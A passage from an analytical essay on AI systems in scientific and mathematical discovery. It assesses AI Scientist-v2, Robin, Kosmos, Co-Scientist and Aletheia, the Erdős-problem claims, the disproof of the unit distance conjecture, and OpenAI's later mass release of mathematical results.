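Co-Scientist also had more control over its steps than AlphaEvolve did. Google DeepMind describes the supervisor as a "freeform planner" that decides which components to run and which directions to explore. The cf-PICI run took two days, but its resemblance to the "several days" of OpenAI's agent level is mostly superficial, because a long run consists of many short tasks and a mistake in one hypothesis does not spoil the others. The system only looks things up in the outside world. Google DeepMind calls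 it one of the first "reliable" multi-agent systems for scientific thinking, but the three tests can't show this, because they cover a few good hypotheses and provide little information about how many bad ones came with them.

The tournament ranked the hypotheses, experts picked the ones worth testing, and laboratory experiments tested those. Only the experiments could show that a hypothesis was right, and they depended entirely on people.

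Co-Scientist clearly meets level 4 if that level only requires an AI to assist with discovery. It suggested two promising treatments that Peltz had not picked himself, and it gave Penadés a new line of research. Google claims no more than this, and describes the system as a research partner, not a replacement for scientific expertise.

The producing reading is harder to apply here, because in biology a hypothesis is only part of a result. Biologists have plenty of plausible ideas, most of which turn out to be wrong, and finding out which ones are right is a large part of the discovery. In mathematics, by contrast, a system that supplies the whole proof has produced nearly all of the result. If testing counts as part of the discovery, people and Co-Scientist produced the liver and leukaemia results together. KIRA6 is probably the best candidate for a new idea that came from the system and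 then passed a test, although the test was only on cells in a dish. The cf-PICI hypothesis was a more impressive piece of reasoning, but Penadés's group had already reached it.

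## Systems that automate the whole research cycle

Co-Scientist stops once it has proposed a hypothesis. Other systems also run experiments, analyse data or write up the results, leaving more of the steps to the model. So far, these systems mostly haven't made better discoveries than AlphaEvolve, although they can take on questions that it can't. This suggests that a lack of autonomy isn't the main thing holding AI back.

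### AI Scientist-v2 and its workshop paper

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, built The AI Scientist-v2 to do machine-learning research. Experiments in this field are programs, so the system can complete the whole research cycle without a laboratory. Its predecessor needed a person to write starting code for each topic, but version 2 needs only a broad theme. Yamada, Lange and colleagues describe in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) how the system proposes ideas and searches a database of papers to see whether they are new. It then builds a working prototype, tunes it, runs the main experiments, and removes parts of the method to see which ones matter.

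Each of these four stages is a tree search. An LLM writes plans and code for several experiments, which run in parallel. The system tries to fix some of the experiments that crash and to improve the most promising of the rest. An LLM then picks the best one as the starting point for the next stage. Another model, which can read images, checks the figures. Finally, the system writes the paper.

*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) classes it among systems that plan from preset templates, and warns that such systems adapt poorly to problems the templates don't cover. Yamada and colleagues call its structure looser than a rigid workflow. Both descriptions seem fair, since people fixed the four stages but the LLM decides which experiments to run in each.

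In 2025, Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop on negative results at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. People gave the system the workshop's theme and got about 20 ideas, then changed the instructions to get about 20 that were more applied. They picked three ideas, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript for each idea without editing it. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which was enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. The other two scored too low. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so about two of three average papers would have been accepted.

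The successful paper tested a way to make neural networks better at handling new combinations of familiar parts. The method penalises large changes in a network's internal representation from one step to the next. It did not help much, and sometimes made training worse. Sakana's researchers later examined the code and found an overlap of about 57% between the training and test data. This could undermine even a negative result, because testing a network on many questions it has already seen makes it harder to detect any improvement on new ones.

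The reviewers seem to have missed the overlap, since neither of the two reviews that Yamada and colleagues published mentions it. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 also thought the penalty applied to the network's hidden state (its running memory), when the code applied it to the representation of the input. Passing peer review at a workshop is weak evidence that a paper is correct, though it is reasonable evidence that the paper is interesting.

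Lu, Lu and colleagues published a fuller account, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, in Nature in March 2026. They built an automated reviewer and found that its scores for the system's papers rose with newer models and more computation. On conference papers more recent than its training data, the reviewer had a balanced accuracy of 66%, the same as people. Unlike people, it erred mainly by accepting too many papers. It accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers in an earlier experiment. The rise in scores is probably real, since the same reviewer judged all the papers, but it doesn't show that the papers were good. Sakana's own researchers thought that none of the three submissions met the standard of the main conference.

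### Robin and a drug for an eye disease

Robin, a system from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse, analyses experimental results and uses them to choose what to test next, while people run the experiments. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025, *Robin*) tried it on dry age-related macular degeneration (AMD), a major cause of blindness. After the user enters the name of a disease, Robin searches the literature with two components, Crow and Falcon, and later analyses data with a third, Finch.

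Robin proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, and an LLM ranked them by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked strategy was to boost phagocytosis, the process by which cells behind the retina swallow and digest debris. Robin then proposed 30 existing drugs and ranked those too. People tested the top five, and one, Y-27632, increased phagocytosis. Robin suggested measuring how this drug changed gene activity in the cells. Finch found a threefold rise in the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells. Robin used the first results to propose more drugs, and people tested ten. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

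*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes the intellectual framework as "entirely AI-driven". This is somewhat overstated. People chose the disease and wrote the prompts that told Finch which kind of analysis to do. Experts' judgements also shaped the instructions for the LLM that ranked the drugs. When the material that Robin proposed feeding to the cells was hard to get, people replaced it with fluorescent beads.

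The size of ripasudil's effect is uncertain. In the preprint, Finch reported a 7.5-fold increase in phagocytosis, but a human analysis of the data found only a 1.75-fold increase. A summary of the work, *put the lab in the loop*, gives Robin's figure as 1.89, so the developers may have corrected it. The comparison with Y-27632 is also weak, because the experiment used ripasudil at five times the concentration. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer incubation.

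Robin's idea was new, but it was a fairly short step from published facts. Both drugs block the same enzyme, and researchers had already suggested such drugs for the wet form of AMD. One paper in Robin's literature search had found that Y-27632 boosts phagocytosis in this type of cell. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Ghareeb defends the novelty by pointing out that the wet and dry forms have different genetic risk factors and diverge as they progress. That is a fair reason to treat dry AMD as a separate question.

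The version Nature published in May 2026 adds tests on cells taken more directly from human tissue. It also adds a less obvious candidate, KL001, an experimental compound that may boost phagocytosis by altering the cells' daily rhythm. Rodriques and colleagues know of no one who had proposed this mechanism before. According to Nature Asia, the treatments still need preclinical and clinical testing.

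Giving Robin the autonomy to choose its own steps added very little. Its developers first let the model decide which tools to call, and found that it almost always called them in the same order. They therefore rewrote Robin as a fixed script, which was more stable and easier to use.

### Kosmos and its twelve-hour runs

Several of Robin's developers released Kosmos in November 2025 through the company Edison Scientific. Kosmos has more freedom than Robin but no laboratory (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025). A scientist supplies a goal and a dataset. In each cycle, Kosmos carries out up to ten literature searches and data analyses, adds summaries of the results to a structured store called a world model, and uses the store to choose the next tasks. It can run for 12 hours, then writes reports in which every statement cites a paper or a piece of code.

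*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at autonomous research, argues that discovery requires coherence over weeks or months, far longer than models could reliably maintain it. The world model avoids part of this problem because each component does a short task and passes on a summary, so no single component has to hold the whole investigation in memory.

An average run reads 1,500 papers and performs 166 analyses. At 15 minutes per paper and two hours per analysis, that would take a person 707 hours, or 4.1 months. Seven collaborating groups estimated, on average, that reaching the same findings would take 6.1 months. The 4.1-month figure measures the amount of work done rather than the amount discovered, since a good scientist might answer the question after reading 50 papers.

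Of the seven discoveries that Mitchener and colleagues present, three reproduce results people had already reached and four add something new. The most original concerns ageing in the entorhinal cortex, a part of the brain that Alzheimer's disease affects early. In data from mice, Kosmos found that neurons there became less active with age in expressing a gene for a flippase, a protein that keeps certain fats on the inner side of a cell's membrane. It tested whether other flippases made up for the loss and found that nine also declined. It then proposed that the fats this leaves exposed act as an "eat me" signal to the brain's immune cells.

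The researchers found the same pattern, though weaker, in another group's mouse data, and a comparable trend in data from people with Alzheimer's disease. These checks make a statistical fluke less likely, but they show only correlations in gene activity. The researchers did not restore the flippases to see whether the neurons survived, so the explanation is promising but still needs to be tested by others.

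Kosmos makes many errors in less selected output. Scientists checked 102 statements from three of its reports and found 79.4% of them accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for data analysis and 82.1% for claims from the literature, but only 57.9% for statements that combined or interpreted results. The last figure is rough because the percentages imply only 19 such statements, 11 of them accurate. At the overall rate, about five of the 25 claims in a typical account of a discovery would be wrong.

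The errors matter most where a discovery depends on interpretation. Mitchener and colleagues report that Kosmos makes excessively strong claims and tends to confuse statistical significance with scientific importance. The direction of its research depends on how the user words the goal, and repeated runs may not reach the same discoveries. No automatic method can pick out the valuable findings, so experts have to read the reports to find them.

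### An audit of 24 systems

The three systems' developers were unusually open about mistakes. Ding and colleagues audited how much other developers disclose about 24 systems that mostly do computational research. The developers released code for 83% of the systems, but released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. They reported checking whether the output was new for only 38%.

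A novelty check may not mean much either. Ding and colleagues describe a study by Si and others in which experts rated an LLM's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. In a follow-up, people carried out both kinds of ideas, and high novelty ratings were a poor predictor of the results.

The audit also examined whether a system's results feed back into its next step, and what determines that step. It classed nine systems as "closed-loop". In seven, including AI Scientist-v2, the loop was mechanical. An internal score or automated reviewer triggered the next run, with no outside test of the hypothesis. An eighth system's developers claimed a closed loop but released no evidence of how it worked. Only CAMEO, a materials-research system from 2020 that did not use an LLM, used an outside check throughout. Physical measurements determined its next experiment.

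Robin seems to come close to this standard, since laboratory results shaped its second list of drugs. Ding and colleagues describe it as a system with physical validation but leave it out of their main comparison, so their finding does not mean that no LLM system has ever closed such a loop.

The audit has other limits. One person did the main coding, and a second checked ten systems by reading only their abstracts. They agreed on 90% of the labels for released materials, but on only 60% for novelty checks and 50% for the level of autonomy. Abstracts often leave out such details, which may explain the disagreement better than any problem with the categories. Ding and colleagues also counted what developers reported, and some developers may have checked novelty without saying so. The figures on code release are therefore fairly reliable, but those on novelty and autonomy are rough.

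### The argument that more scaffolding won't be enough

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that these weaknesses come from how developers train and use LLMs, and that larger models and better scaffolds won't remove them. They accept that current systems are useful partners for scientists. Their claim concerns natural science, where a test can take months and its result needs interpretation.

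Part of the argument is that AI systems draw research towards questions with plenty of data and a clear score, because they need something to measure. In the search for better battery materials, for instance, a system can optimise how well a material conducts ions, but people have to decide whether conductivity matters more than stability or ease of manufacture.

Journals leave out most failed experiments and the practical knowledge that researchers pick up in the laboratory, so a model trained on papers learns little about when to abandon an idea. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of more than 25,000 runs in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. Kosmos did give up a hypothesis about flippases when the data contradicted it, but its developers chose that run as a highlight, so it is weak evidence of how often Kosmos does this.

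Bisht and colleagues also argue that training models to give answers people prefer makes their ideas too similar. They gave 12 models from four companies about 100 papers in materials science and biology, and asked for new hypotheses extending each paper. On a standard measure of similarity, hypotheses for the materials papers scored 0.72 when they came from the same model and 0.64 when they came from different companies' models. Taking ten hypotheses from ten models instead of one model raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6.

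This suggests that asking several models adds little variety, but the experiment compares models only with one another, and ten researchers asked to extend the same paper might also produce similar ideas. The experiment also doesn't isolate the cause of the similarity, because it doesn't include the same models before preference training. Bisht and colleagues say only that the results are consistent with their explanation.

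Bisht and colleagues argue that better models won't solve these problems on their own, because more published successes cannot teach a model what failed experiments would. That seems right for a model that learns only from papers, but the argument is much weaker for one that also learns from its own experiments. They recommend a similar approach themselves, in which developers train models on simulations and records of failed hypotheses. Their argument is therefore best read as a case against one way of building AI scientists, and they say they don't consider AI scientists impossible.

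They also consider the reply that human scientists are biased and follow the consensus too. They answer that science as a whole corrects individual errors through criticism and replication, and that a second AI system would often share the errors of the first. This is a good reason to want an outside check, but people or laboratories could provide one even if an AI did the rest of the research.

### More freedom or a better evaluator

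AlphaEvolve had far less freedom than any of these systems, yet it set new mathematical records, while AI Scientist-v2, using models of roughly the same generation, produced a flawed workshop paper. The most likely reason is AlphaEvolve's evaluator. AI Scientist-v2 relies largely on LLMs to judge its experiments, and they missed overlapping data in one of them. Overlap usually makes results look better, so a search for the best-looking experiment might even favour one with this flaw.

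This comparison isn't controlled, because people gave AlphaEvolve problems that a program could score, and nobody has a program that can score explanations of why certain neurons die in old age. Freedom to choose its own steps lets a system work on such questions, but doesn't make its answers reliable. A better test would give one model the same scored problem several times, with a different amount of freedom each time.

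AI Scientist-v2 comes closer than AlphaEvolve to the originating reading of level 4 because it proposed its own research questions within a theme. But people chose three of its roughly 40 ideas, and the results were modest. Robin and Kosmos better fit the producing reading, though people had to test Robin's ideas and Kosmos's main discovery has yet to be tested experimentally. The survey *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) found that agents were mostly automating existing workflows, and described inventing new methods and concepts as a future step. Some developers still deliberately keep people in charge of the research direction. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), from November, describes a system in which scientists normally select the hypotheses, though the system also has a mode in which it selects its own.

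Mathematics is the main case where a system can work freely and still have its results rigorously checked. Lean verifies a finished proof the same way regardless of how the system found it, which is why Bisht and colleagues exempt mathematics from their argument.

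## From Erdős problems to the unit distance conjecture, late 2025 to May 2026

In November 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5 as "not autonomous" but useful to scientists who already knew their subject. Six months later, another of its models disproved the unit distance conjecture, which had stood for 80 years. In between, AI systems solved a number of smaller open problems, but also produced many wrong answers and many that others had published long before.

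### GPT-5 as an assistant

OpenAI's *Early experiments in accelerating science with GPT‑5* (2025) collects case studies the company wrote with outside scientists. In one, a change in human immune cells had puzzled a team of immunologists for months. GPT-5 proposed a probable cause within minutes of being given their unpublished chart, and an experiment it suggested confirmed the idea. In another, mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke were stuck on the last step of a decades-old problem. GPT-5 gave them an idea about how one odd number breaks a pattern, and they completed the proof.

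These cases fit well with the reading of level 4 in which AI assists scientists. The scientists defined the questions, criticised the model's ideas and checked the results. But OpenAI picked the cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often GPT-5 helped. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model could be sensitive to warm-up problems, so part of the skill lay in how the expert led up to the question.

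### Erdős problems with forgotten solutions

Sawhney and Sellke's problem came from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions and offered cash prizes for many of them. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website to track them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Bloom also worked out the most sensible version of problems that Erdős had stated unclearly. AI companies thus got a long list of precise questions of widely varying difficulty, and other people had already done much of the framing.

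The label "open" on this list only means that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. In October 2025, OpenAI managers claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open problems and made progress on 11 others, according to Live Science's *OpenAI's internal AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem*. Bloom and others pointed out that mathematicians had already solved the ten, and GPT-5 had found their solutions in old papers. The managers deleted their posts.

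Two amateurs made a similar mistake that Christmas. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, were giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. They had noticed that it made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier. Barreto announced a solution to Problem 333 as the first that an AI had found by itself. Within hours, another user found that Erdős had resolved the problem in 1977.

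By 4 January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had solved Problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others, and nobody could find an earlier proof. Harmonic's system Aristotle verified the new proof in Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the problem as a minor one that was solved with known methods.

Price would give a chatbot's solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeat this until the solution seemed to work. Aletheia's scaffold does something similar automatically. His most significant result concerns primitive sets, which are collections of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that he gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify such solutions, so he and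 Barreto needed mathematicians to check them. Several, including Terence Tao, became their co-authors.

### Aletheia's attempt at 700 problems

People rarely announce their failures, so a list of solved problems says little about how often AI succeeds. Google DeepMind tried to find out by running Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open in December 2025, a study it reported in full as Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. The companion paper on Aletheia gives these counts:

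| Outcome | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker let through | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |

Most of the 13 were not new. In five cases Aletheia had found a published solution, and one of these was Problem 333. In four more it had worked out an answer that people later found in the literature. One of these four problems was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. A 1981 paper had answered another in a passing remark, apparently without its authors noticing that they had solved an Erdős problem. The remaining four results were new, but two of them solved only part of a problem. Feng and colleagues conclude that many of the open problems had remained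 unsolved because they were obscure rather than hard.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) objects to treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include solutions found in the existing literature and the 700 include problems that were never really open. The error rate among answers that passed Aletheia's checker is more informative. About two thirds of those that people could grade were wrong. The checker still saved people from reading hundreds of bad answers, but having a language model read a prose proof was clearly not enough to establish that the proof was right.

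Feng and colleagues graded these results on their two scales. On the autonomy scale, level H means the core mathematics comes from people, level C means people and the AI both contribute something essential, and level A means the AI supplies the core mathematics. A result still counts as level H if the AI only inspired a mathematician's idea. All four new Erdős results were at level A, but three had negligible novelty and the fourth had minor novelty, so a headline saying that AI had autonomously solved four open problems would have been accurate but quite misleading.

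### First Proof

One way to avoid forgotten solutions is to use questions whose answers nobody has published. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, released ten questions from their own research. They had proved the answers but kept the proofs encrypted for a week while anyone could try the questions.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both took part in First Proof. OpenAI's internal model got about five of the ten problems right after expert review, and a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's solutions, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. Aletheia did much better than it had on the Erdős problems, but First Proof's questions were already known to have proofs that the people who posed them could find.

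The two scores are not directly comparable. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that the organisers set no rules for the first round and graded nothing themselves, so it isn't clear how much people helped. They ran the second round, in which the best system solved six problems, as a formal benchmark and tested four systems themselves. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were scaffolds that academic teams had built around public models. Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) adds that experts refereed the solutions for writing quality as well as correctness.

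### The unit distance problem

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly distance 1 apart among n points in the plane. Nine points spaced 1 apart in a row give eight such pairs, and a 3 by 3 grid with the same spacing gives 12. A large square grid gives about 2n.

In 1946 Erdős found that a finer grid gives more pairs at distance 1. If neighbouring grid points are 1/5 apart, two points are at distance 1 when they are five steps apart along a row or column, or three steps apart in one direction and four in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². A point far from the edge now has 12 others at distance 1 instead of four, so there are about 6n pairs.

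More generally, one picks a number m that is the sum of two squares in many ways, and shrinks the grid so that a distance of √m becomes 1. With m = 5, each point has eight neighbours at distance 1. With m = 5 × 13 it has 16, and with m = 5 × 13 × 17 it has 32. But as m grows, the grid needs more points, or most of these neighbours fall outside it. Choosing the best m for n points gives about n<sup>1 + C/log log n</sup> pairs, where C is a constant. Since log log n grows without limit, C/log log n shrinks towards zero.

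Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of points could do substantially better, meaning that the maximum is n<sup>1 + o(1)</sup>, where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. He eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. The best known upper bound, from 1984, is a constant times n<sup>4/3</sup>, well above the conjectured maximum.

OpenAI's model proved that for some fixed δ greater than zero, there are arbitrarily large values of n for which n points can be arranged with at least n<sup>1 + δ</sup> pairs at unit distance. Any such δ disproves the conjecture, however small. Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues (2026) simplified the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* and obtained a δ of about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>. For n<sup>δ</sup> to reach even 2, n would need about 5 × 10<sup>36</sup> digits. Will Sawin, one of those colleagues, soon raised δ to just over 0.014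 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). With this δ, the lower bound on pairs per point grows by about 1% each time n doubles. The true growth rate is still unknown, since 1.014 is well below 4/3, the exponent in the best known upper bound.

### How the construction works

The points of a square grid can represent the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes split into two factors in this system, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). We can choose either factor of each such prime in m, which is why each new prime doubled the number of neighbours above. Erdős kept the number system fixed and used more and more primes.

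The model's construction keeps the primes fixed and changes the number system. It uses a sequence of systems that contain i and more and more irrational numbers. In well-chosen systems, the same prime splits into more and more factors, so the number of choices keeps growing without larger primes. The simplified proof needs only the prime 101.

A number in one of these systems has many coordinates, so the numbers form a grid in a high-dimensional space. The construction takes all the grid points in a bounded region and keeps only one coordinate of each, a complex number that gives a point in the plane. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* compares the result to a flattened shadow. Because of a special symmetry in these number systems, a number with size 1 in one coordinate has size 1 in all of them. Adding such a number to a grid point therefore moves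 it only a short way in the high-dimensional space, and moves the corresponding point in the plane by exactly 1.

An example with invented figures shows why this gives a fixed power of n. Suppose a system with f coordinates gives n = 1,000<sup>f</sup> points, each with 2<sup>f</sup> neighbours at distance 1. Since 2 is about 1,000<sup>0.1</sup>, each point has about n<sup>0.1</sup> neighbours, whatever f is, and the total is on the order of n<sup>1.1</sup> pairs. The real figures are far less favourable, but the same reasoning applies.

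But the grids usually become sparser as the number systems become richer, which could cancel the gain. The proof avoids this by using Golod–Shafarevich theory to obtain an infinite tower of number systems in which the sparseness per coordinate stays bounded and the chosen primes keep splitting. Number theorists knew these towers well and had used them to pack spheres and design error-correcting codes.

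Sawin explains why people might have missed the idea. The obvious way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one richer number system and take larger and larger pieces of it. Every such system gives Erdős's bound again, so a mathematician who tried this would see no sign that changing the system could help.

### One prompt and no search scaffold

The model was a general-purpose reasoning model. OpenAI (2026) says it did not train the model specifically for mathematics, give it a scaffold to search through proof strategies, or aim it at this problem. Researchers were testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. A reader commenting on Computational Complexity's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026) points out that an AI wrote the prompt and that the task was to prove or disprove the conjecture. Scientific American reports that the model produced hundreds of pages of reasoning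 and calculation.

Alon and colleagues state that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and that people then improved the presentation using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, read a version of the model's reasoning and noticed that most of it was an attempt to build a counterexample. The model went through ideas from many areas quite quickly, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial idea.

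Some people doubted that the AI had produced the proof autonomously. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the proof was AI-assisted, not AI-generated, and an anonymous commenter on the blog Computational Complexity was certain that OpenAI had tried many prompts and tuned the system after failures. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog, thought the distinction was more of a continuum but sided with Alon and colleagues.

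The doubters are right that the evidence is limited. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* notes that OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the reasoning. Outside experts did not see the original output, so the account of how the model found the proof rests mostly on OpenAI's word. But nobody has produced evidence of hidden help, and trying many prompts would not mean that OpenAI supplied the idea.

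A later experiment makes the result look less dependent on one secret model. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a scaffold that ran many copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the problem without internet access. The scaffold carried notes on failures from one round to the next, and after 15 rounds of exploration it arrived at the same central design. This is weaker evidence than the original result because the scaffold's developers already knew that a counterexample existed when they chose the problem. Still, it suggests that a model with a good scaffold can do some of what OpenAI's model did without one.

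The proof is not in doubt. Sellke and Sawhney, by then at OpenAI, checked it first, and the company then asked outside mathematicians to verify it. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a 14,831-line Lean version that assumes two older theorems. A second, independent Lean version relies on the same two.

### How original the idea was

Bloom thinks a human discoverer would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős consistently believed, persist with other number systems, and know enough about infinite towers to see that existing theory could complete the argument, which he considers an unlikely combination. Another of the nine, Melanie Matchett Wood, believes that a group with the right expertise would have found a counterexample if it had spent as long looking for one as the nine spent studying the model's. But she adds that nobody had a reason to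 assemble such a group.

Wood's claim is plausible, though it is easier to believe after seeing the answer. Jacob Tsimerman, also among the nine, warns against calling a finished proof obvious. He had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems and failed. He had thought of using richer and richer systems, but found them "very scary" because the construction can be set up in so many ways and it is hard to keep one's intuition.

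To make the question more precise, Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by roughly the length of the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. An expert could guess k yes-or-no hints in at most 2<sup>k</sup> attempts, so a search could feasibly find a proof that needs few hints. For the unit distance proof, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. A later one would be to try number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers suspects that the full list is short, and that the 2011 solution of Erdős's related problem about distinct distances would need a much longer one. He admits to "speculating wildly", and nobody has measured either list.

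Mathematicians have emphasized different things about the model. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that it "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Shankar wrote that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". Both can be right if an original idea can be a new use for existing tools, as it often is in human mathematics. Most published research would not meet the standard that Bubeck's remark implies.

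A more awkward objection is that the model's paper left out closely related earlier work, as Wood found. When a human author does this, colleagues assume that the author didn't know the work and had the idea independently, but they can't assume this of a model that was trained on most of the literature. The missing citations make it hard to say how much the model added to earlier work, though none of the nine found an earlier paper that applied these towers to the unit distance problem.

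The result has also led to further work. Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. Bloom had earlier wondered whether the counterexample would teach mathematicians much about geometry, since it brought no new geometric tools.

### What people expected at the start of 2026

In early 2026, Tao estimated that 1% to 2% of open problems were simple enough for existing AI tools to solve with minimal human help, and said that harder problems still needed more guidance. The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering* reports this estimate and quotes OpenAI's Kevin Weil, who said when asked about groundbreaking discoveries, "I don't think models are there yet." In February, Feng and colleagues wrote that no autonomous result had come close to the standard of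 the top five mathematics journals.

The percentage Tao estimated held up well for several months. In May, a Google DeepMind team reported that its best system had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or about 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Quanta Magazine notes that the team used only problems with a formal statement, which may not be typical of open Erdős problems.

The kind of problem that AI solved then changed. Tao's remark and the results up to then suggested that AI would solve easy problems that nobody had worked on very hard. In April, Bloom published a list of ten Erdős problems, partly to show that many of them were much deeper than that. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of them eventually. OpenAI's model solved one of the ten, the unit distance problem, about a month later. Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*,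 one of the top journals, "without any hesitation".

Gowers also predicted that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than expected. On 1 August, OpenAI released ten more results from its Astra model in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with Lean proofs. The mass releases followed in the autumn.

### What people and the model each did

Erdős chose the problem, and Bloom put it on the list of questions worth attempting. The conjecture was already precise, so little framing was left to do. The model did make one choice that a researcher usually makes. It tried to disprove the conjecture, which most experts expected to be true.

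The model also determined every mathematical step, whereas AlphaEvolve depended on a scaffold and an evaluator to keep its search going. People checked, improved and explained the proof. On the scales of Feng and colleagues, the proof would rank at level A for autonomy and, if Gowers is right about the journal, as a major advance for significance.

This result fits the producing reading much more clearly than anything from 2025, because the model came up with the central idea, which experts had failed to find. It doesn't fit the originating reading. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics so far has come from working through whole lists of problems, while a mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply.

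The proof is also better evidence about agents than an AlphaEvolve record, because the model kept a very long argument coherent without a scaffold to correct it. But OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how many other problems in the collection the model failed on, or how many false proofs it produced. Those failures would matter much more in an agent acting alone for several days.

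## Hundreds of proofs at once: mathematics in October and November 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. OpenAI said the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The company had not disclosed the number of problems attempted when it announced the unit distance result. Over the next seven weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic announced more major results, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

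According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model's training began on 28 August. By 21 September it had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. The pace surprised OpenAI's mathematicians, and the company asked an independent group of researchers how to publish the remaining results. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten among the group's members.

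### What OpenAI disclosed about the run

Most of the results each came from one prompt to one AI agent, as Dent reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). "Agent" here seems to mean a single running copy of the model rather than a team. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation.

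Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly convert this to 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. They conclude that OpenAI, which had previously used swarms of 10,000 agents, can't have done so here. The model made progress on about one in 11 of the problems it attempted. If the failed attempts cost about as much as the successful ones, each result therefore cost $1,000 to $11,000, which is very cheap compared with a mathematician's salary.

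A few results may have used far more compute than the average, and at least one important paper, on the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from the standard procedure. The compute figure also doesn't show whether only one copy ran, because three copies working for one hour use as much compute as one copy working for three.

OpenAI disclosed much less about what the model was given and what it wrote. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs. The same ten came with summaries of the model's attempts. OpenAI calls these summaries "reasoning traces", a name Leech and colleagues consider misleading. The missing prompts matter because even a small hint can help a lot. In one problem, AlphaEvolve left out about eleven times as many points once its users told it that a better answer existed. Probably nobody wrote expert hints for 4,000 problems, but OpenAI could have done so for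 a few of the most important ones.

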